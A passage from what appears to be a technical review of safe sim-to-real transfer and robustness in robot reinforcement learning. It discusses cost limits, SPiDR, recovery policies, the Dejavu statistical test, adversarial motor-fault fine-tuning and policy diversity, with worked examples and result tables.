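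The two methods without a cost limit may have done so badly partly because of the reward. At every step, the arm lost reward equal to its distance from the target, but the losses stopped when it hit a joint limit and the episode ended. Ending an episode early could therefore leave the arm with a higher total reward. The cost offsets this advantage because it equals the distance multiplied by the number of steps left, which is the reward the arm would have lost by staying where it was. But this makes the cost a poor measure of danger. With 60 steps left, the cost is 18 if the arm hits the limit 30 centimetres from the target and 0.6 if it hits the limit one centimetre away, even if the strain on the joint is the same.

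In a second task, the arm had to grasp a five-centimetre box without hitting its stand. After 100 episodes with the box in one position, grasp success on the real robot rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost fell to zero. These percentages are consistent with one attempt for each of the five seeds. If so, successes rose from one to three, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. The team compared the full method only with the unchanged policy in this task, so the result doesn't show which part of the method helped.

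Neither task tests a large dynamics shift. Pre-training for the first task varied the simulated joints' stiffness and damping from 10 to 1,000, and the values that matched the real arm were 10 and 20. Josifovski and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the real system stays within the randomized range, and that it can't detect when this assumption fails.

### Safety models with the wrong physics

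A policy can meet a cost limit in every training run and still break it on a robot. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1. Policies trained with domain randomization satisfied the limit in simulation but clearly violated it on both robots.

Averaging over simulators can cause this. Suppose the limit is 0.1, and the policy's cost is 0 in half of the simulators and 0.2 in the other half. The average just meets the limit, but if the real robot resembles the second half, the policy's cost on it is twice the limit.

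SPiDR applies each action in several simulators with different parameters and adds a penalty to the cost proportional to how much the predicted next states vary. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations where the simulators' predictions differ. It stayed within the safety limit on both robots, with no noticeable loss in the Go1's walking performance.

However, disagreement reveals only some kinds of error. If every simulator has a rigid floor, they will all predict that the foot doesn't sink in. SPiDR did pass one simulated race-car test in which the training simulator lacked some of the relevant physics, so the penalty can help even then. SPiDR's formal guarantee applies to a policy that stays fixed after transfer, but fine-tuning changes the policy.

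Recovery policies have a similar problem. The A1's controller takes over when the body moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second. On the slippery floor, the robot would need at least 25 centimetres to stop from that speed instead of two, so a threshold that works on firm ground may trigger recovery far too late. The review *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a policy can keep succeeding at its task after transfer while triggering interventions too late.

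A safety model can also be too cautious. Yang and colleagues tried Recovery RL, an older method that trains a safety critic in simulation to predict when a fall is likely. During the first policy update on the real catwalk task, Recovery RL used the recovery policy for 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% under their own rules, though the robot didn't fall with either. They also found that a recovery controller based on a physics model and tuned in simulation worked better on the robot than a recovery policy learned in simulation. They suggest that the controller transferred better because it had fewer parameters to tune.

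Yang and colleagues set the safety limits by adjusting them on the real A1 while it ran a random policy. When the limits were too loose for two-leg balancing, the controller took over too late for the robot to spread its feet. Daneshmand and colleagues also rely on a hand-designed safe region, because regions learned in simulation often didn't match the real robot. But their recovery policy still comes from simulation, and it could fail if friction is far outside its training range.

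Thresholds can also adapt to the current conditions. In *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate physical parameters while the robot moves and use them to decide when to switch to a recovery policy. In real-world tests, which included slippery floors and loads of up to eight kilograms, the robot had a collision rate 2.36 times lower and moved 19.8% faster than with an earlier system that didn't adapt.

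### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the simulator

The most direct way to handle an inaccurate simulator is to judge safety using data from the target environment, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) do in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. In their method, Dejavu, a policy already known to be safe keeps running while a possible replacement trains in a simulator. Importance weights then convert the costs recorded under the safe policy into an estimate of the replacement's cost, as in high-confidence policy improvement.

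The test works like a series of bets that the new policy's expected cost is below the limit. It starts with a capital of 1, which grows when a trajectory has a low weighted cost and shrinks when it has a high one. If the policy is unsafe, the bets don't make money on average, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. One can therefore check the capital after every trajectory and adopt the policy as soon as the capital reaches 20.

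The risk normally grows as tests of this kind are repeated, as Thomas found for high-confidence policy improvement. Dejavu instead divides a fixed total risk among all future tests. In its simplest form, the first test gets half of the total, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. In the experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%, including the risk that the first policy was already unsafe.

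Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated tasks with 20 seeds each. Dejavu stayed within its risk limit and earned more reward than SPiDR. High-confidence policy improvement was also safe but hardly improved the policy. CPO, which learned directly in the target environment under a cost constraint, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit. This suggests that adding a cost constraint to fine-tuning, as on the KUKA arm, doesn't ensure that every intermediate policy satisfies it.

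Dejavu needs a lot of data. Its budget on two of the tasks was ten million steps, which would take a robot 56 hours at 50 actions a second. The new policy also can't learn from the current policy's recordings, because the test would no longer be independent. This rules out ordinary fine-tuning on a robot. The guarantee also assumes that the dynamics stay the same and that the importance weights stay below a known maximum. If the weights exceed that maximum, the method caps them and may underestimate the cost.

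### Rare but severe violations

Even a perfectly enforced limit on expected cost allows occasional disasters. Suppose the cost is the force in newtons by which an arm exceeds a safe level, and the limit is an average of 1 per episode. An arm that stays within the safe level for 999 episodes and exceeds it by 900 newtons in the next has an average cost of 0.9, so it satisfies the constraint and Dejavu would not reject it.

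A cost function can fail to reflect how severe a violation is. In Josifovski and colleagues' grasping task, every collision had a cost of 100, whether the arm touched the stand or crashed into it. Besides using the average cost, they stopped the robot whenever it collided and set the joint limits 10° short of the mechanical ones. These limits protect the joints in every episode, but stopping after a collision can't prevent the first impact.

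Another option is to learn the whole distribution of costs instead of just its average. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) combines this with a constrained Markov decision process, so an engineer can make the policy more or less cautious after deployment. But a robot has the least data on rare, severe events, and a distribution learned in simulation may be inaccurate for them.

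A recovery policy responds to the robot's current state, so it could prevent a rare accident that a limit on average cost would permit, provided it took over early enough under the real physics. The cost limit could also discourage the learning policy from entering states that require recovery. Neither Daneshmand and colleagues nor Josifovski and colleagues tested the two together.

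## Robustness to other disturbances after fine-tuning

A robot that has relearned to walk on a slippery floor may later have to carry a load or cope with a weak motor. Most fine-tuning studies test a policy only in the environment where it learned, so they don't show whether recovery there makes the policy better or worse elsewhere. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) examined this with simulated motor faults. They fine-tuned policies under three conditions and tested each policy under all three.

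### Simulating motor faults

The faults scale the policy's commands:

executed command = (1 + δ) × intended command

Each motor has its own δ, which stays the same for a whole episode. At δ = −0.3, the motor delivers 70% of the commanded torque. In the normal condition δ is zero, and in the random condition the simulator draws it uniformly from the allowed range, which is ±0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and ±0.5 for Ant.

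In the adversarial condition, a search algorithm called differential evolution looks for the most harmful combination of faults:

1. Start with a population of random fault combinations.
2. Make a variant of each one by adding the scaled difference between two others to the most harmful combination so far, and mixing the result with the original.
3. Run the pre-trained policy with each variant, and keep the variant if it lowers the average return.
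4. Repeat for many generations.

In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) ran the search for 30 generations, with 45 combinations per generation for Hopper and 120 for Ant. Even at one episode per combination, Hopper requires 1,350 episodes, so the search needs a simulator.

The 2025 study ran a new search for its tests, but again targeted the pre-trained policy. A fine-tuned policy's adversarial scores therefore measure how well it handles the pre-trained policy's weaknesses. The fine-tuned policy may have new weaknesses that nobody searched for.

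Ayabe and colleagues pre-trained the policies for five million steps on expert recordings with TD3+BC, which maximizes the critic's estimate minus the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. They then fine-tuned with ordinary TD3 for a million steps, or nearly 14 hours of motion for Ant. They dropped the distance penalty because the recorded action may be wrong when a motor is faulty. In a separate test, keeping the penalty slowed learning and slightly lowered the final scores.

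During fine-tuning, faults occurred with probability q, which was 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for the other two robots. The paper's text describes q as a probability per episode, but its pseudocode samples faults at every step. In the random and adversarial tests, the faults were always present.

### Three ways of fine-tuning, three tests

The scores, again from 0 (random actions) to 100 (expert), are averages over five training runs with 100 test episodes each.

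| Robot | Fine-tuning condition | Normal test | Random test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | None | 111.1 | 62.9 | 13.7 |
| | Normal | 88.5 | 78.5 | 16.7 |
| | Random | 102.5 | 95.8 | 57.4 |
| | Adversarial | 84.3 | 89.3 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 96.6 | 75.0 | 12.1 |
| | Normal | 92.7 | 73.4 | 41.0 |
| | Random | 93.7 | 82.7 | 51.7 |
| | Adversarial | 89.7 | 73.8 | 55.3 |
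| Ant | None | 119.9 | 86.6 | −21.0 |
| | Normal | 127.7 | 103.4 | 32.9 |
| | Random | 134.2 | 104.6 | 56.2 |
| | Adversarial | 130.0 | 99.6 | 91.6 |

Learning to handle one kind of fault rarely made a policy worse at handling the other. Hopper's adversarially fine-tuned policy scored 83.5 in the adversarial test, and its score with random faults rose from 62.9 to 89.3. In the two fault tests, scores fell only on HalfCheetah with random faults, and always by less than two points.

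Adversarial fine-tuning lowered Hopper's score in the normal test by 26.8 points, to 76% of its previous value. Fine-tuning without any faults lowered it by 22.6 points, so only about four points of the loss seem to be due to the adversarial faults. The corresponding figure for HalfCheetah is three points. On Ant, all three kinds of fine-tuning raised the normal score.

Differences of one or two points in this table mean little. The published standard errors treat the 500 test episodes as independent, although they come from only five training runs.

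### Why matching conditions usually works best

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works best when its conditions match those of the test. Among the fine-tuned policies, this held in every random and adversarial test, but random fine-tuning beat normal fine-tuning in all three normal tests.

A simplified motor shows why matching might help and why random faults do so little harm. Suppose the ideal torque is 1 and a fault reduces the motor's output by 30%. A policy that compensates fully has to command 1.43, which is 43% too much for a healthy motor. If the fault is present half the time and the policy can't detect it, the command that minimizes the mean squared error in torque is 1.14, which produces 14% too much torque without the fault and 20% too little with it.

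With random faults between −30% and +30%, the best command is 0.97. Weak and strong motors need opposite corrections, so the policy hardly has to change. A real policy can do somewhat better because it observes joint velocities, which a weak leg soon affects.

If the future fault is unknown, the choice between random and adversarial fine-tuning depends on how often severe faults occur and how much damage they do. Suppose every episode is either normal or has adversarial faults. By the scores in the table, adversarial fine-tuning has a higher average score than random fine-tuning only if adversarial faults occur in more than 41% of episodes for Hopper, 53% for HalfCheetah or 11% for Ant. Real faults are unlikely to hit a policy's weakest points that often, so random fine-tuning, which is domain randomization applied to motor strength, seems a sensible default. But if a single fall would wreck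 the robot, the worst score matters more than the average, and adversarial fine-tuning had the highest worst score on all three robots.

### Faults that change at every step

The clearest case of a policy becoming weaker comes from an additional experiment with a different kind of fault, which changed at every step. A gradient method adjusted δ five times per step, each time in the direction that most reduced the critic's estimate for the current action.

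On Ant, three million steps of fine-tuning with constant adversarial faults raised the score under those faults from −21.0 to 118.5 but lowered the score under changing faults from 72.1 to 49.6. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, fine-tuning with constant faults also improved the scores under changing faults. Fine-tuning with changing faults improved both of Ant's scores, to 103.1 under constant faults and 97.1 under changing ones. But it isn't a general solution, because on HalfCheetah it lowered the normal score from 96.6 to 70.1.

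The step-by-step attack is also weaker than the worst possible attack. The pre-trained Ant policy scored 72.1 under the changing faults and −21.0 under the constant ones. A perfect step-by-step attacker would do at least as much damage as the worst constant fault, because it could repeat that fault at every step. This attack relies on the critic, which can be wrong about which faults do the most harm.

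### Scheduling the disturbances

A fixed q exposes the policy to as many faults at the start of fine-tuning as at the end. Ayabe and colleagues also tried raising q at a constant rate, and adjusting it to the policy's performance:

change in q = η × (R̄ₙ − R̄ₙ₋₁)

R̄ₙ is a smoothed test score and η sets how strongly q responds. Faults become more frequent as the score improves and less frequent as it drops. When one adds up the changes, the intermediate scores cancel, so as long as q stays between 0 and 1,

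current q = initial q + η × (current R̄ − initial R̄)

The schedule therefore doesn't keep making training harder. If the policy's score returns to its initial level, so does q.

The paper includes a proof that changing q is safe if the policy has improved enough beforehand. "Safe" here refers to the average return over the current mixture of normal and disturbed conditions. The proof therefore doesn't rule out worse performance under normal conditions, because gains under disturbed conditions can offset the loss.

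The adaptive schedule preserved performance in the normal test better than the linear one. After three million steps, the adversarial scores under the two schedules differed by less than three points on every robot, but in the normal test the adaptive schedule led by 21 points on Hopper, 4 on HalfCheetah and 7 on Ant. According to the paper, a steadily rising q fills the replay buffer with disturbed transitions, so the policy gets too little practice at normal walking.

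The Hopper result is shaky, though. With the adaptive schedule, Hopper's normal score was 100.2 after one million steps, 75.0 after two million and 97.5 after three million. At two million steps, the linear schedule scored 12 points higher. The team also chose the adaptive schedule's settings by their average score on the same three tests, but set the linear schedule to match the adaptive schedule's average exposure to faults.

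*RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. Its schedule increases the noise in images and actions when the success rate is high and reduces it when the rate is low. With rotated images and noisy actions together, success was 82.1% with the schedule and 78.7% without it. The schedule made no difference with action noise alone. The method also penalizes large policy changes between updates and sharp reactions to small changes in the image. A competing method that rewarded only task success got worse the longer it trained on new tasks with rotated images and noisy actions.

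### Narrower behaviour and small disturbances

Fine-tuning tends to narrow the range of actions a policy takes, which could make the policy either steadier or less adaptable. Sun and Song (2026), in *From Prior to Pro*, measured this narrowing with their method DICE-RL. It starts from a policy that imitates human demonstrations and turns random noise z into an action, so it can propose many actions in the same state s. DICE-RL freezes this policy and learns a small correction f:

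action = π_pre(s, z) + f(s, z)

A penalty keeps the correction small. The algorithm lifts the penalty only where the critic predicts an improvement and the prediction is below the return the robot earned. The second condition guards against overestimates by the critic. While collecting data, the robot also compares several candidate actions and performs the one with the highest estimate.

The main experiments covered four simulated manipulation tasks, with five seeds and 20 or 50 demonstrations per task. On the hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, success rose from 45% to over 90% in about 2,000 episodes.

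Sun and Song then compared the policies before and after fine-tuning. They sampled many actions in states from the demonstrations and estimated the entropy, a measure of how spread out the actions were. States where the estimated value rose most also had the largest drops in entropy. In a typical run of the tool task, the spread of actions narrowed mainly around the insertion and changed little while the arm moved through free space.

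They also started pairs of runs from nearby states s₀ and s₀′ and tracked the squared distance between them, relative to the start:

c(t) = ‖sₜ − sₜ′‖² / ‖s₀ − s₀′‖²

If two runs start two centimetres apart and end one centimetre apart, c falls to 0.25, although the actual distances were between the image encoder's internal features rather than positions in space. The fine-tuned policy's runs usually stayed closer together than those of the original policy or the human demonstrators. Its success rate also declined more gradually as random noise disturbed a growing share of its actions, from 10% to 90%. Part of this advantage may reflect that it was already better at the task.

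Sun and Song claim only that the policy resists small disturbances near its usual path. A lasting fault is harder to correct. Suppose the policy halves any position error at every step, but a faulty motor adds one millimetre each time. The error from a single knock would fade quickly, but the motor fault would leave a permanent error of two millimetres. One of their real-robot tasks, fitting a gear onto a rod, tolerated an error of only about one millimetre.

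A narrow policy may also have no alternative if something blocks its usual route. In a simulated obstacle-avoidance task, Longhini and colleagues counted the routes that a policy could complete at least 80% of the time. The pre-trained policy met this threshold on 20 of 24 routes. After standard fine-tuning, overall success was 98% or more, but the policies met the threshold on only one to six routes on average. With the diversity bonus, they kept seven to ten.

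Whether those spare routes help depends on the disturbance. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that preserving varied behaviour improved generalization under large perturbations in simple grid worlds. But on the ANYmal with a locked joint, the policy that always walked to the same goal succeeded more often than the varied one. More varied routes also might not prevent the loss reported in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), where supervised fine-tuning on one task made a robot model worse at other tasks, and its broader skills didn't carry over to new object positions and camera angles in the task it had just learned.

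### Would simulation-trained policies behave the same way?

Learning from recordings or demonstrations before fine-tuning probably made some of these policies unusually fragile. Ayabe and colleagues (2024) compared policies trained on recordings with policies trained by trial and error in the simulator. On HalfCheetah, adversarial faults cut the return by 90% for TD3+BC, which was trained on recordings, but by only 63% for SAC and 12% for PPO, which were trained in the simulator. A simulation-trained HalfCheetah policy may therefore gain less from adversarial fine-tuning. On Hopper, simulation training offered no such protection, and PPO, SAC and TD3 each lost about 86%.

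The study attributes the fragility to the narrow range of situations in expert recordings, but speed may also matter. Without faults, the TD3+BC policy earned 11,713 and PPO earned 6,822, and much of HalfCheetah's reward comes from running fast. When TD3+BC learned from mediocre recordings instead, it earned only 5,739 without faults but lost just 38% of that with them. The broader recordings may have helped, but a slower runner may also be easier to keep stable.

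Altering the expert data alone did not make the policies robust. With TD3+BC, inserting adversarially disturbed actions into the data reduced Hopper's return without faults from 3,597 to 353. The recorded outcomes still came from the original actions, so the policy learned the wrong consequences for the disturbed ones.

Motor faults are also only one kind of dynamics shift. A fault that scales the command has no effect when the command is zero, whereas a heavy load pulls on the robot all the time and a slippery floor matters whenever a foot touches it. Ayabe and colleagues exclude delays and motors that reach their maximum torque. Robustness to one of these changes may not carry over to another, just as Qiao and colleagues' policy coped better with restricted joints than with a new body shape. A more direct test would be to take the two-legged robot that Dai and colleagues adapted to a 15-kilogram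 load and put it on their oily floor without further training.
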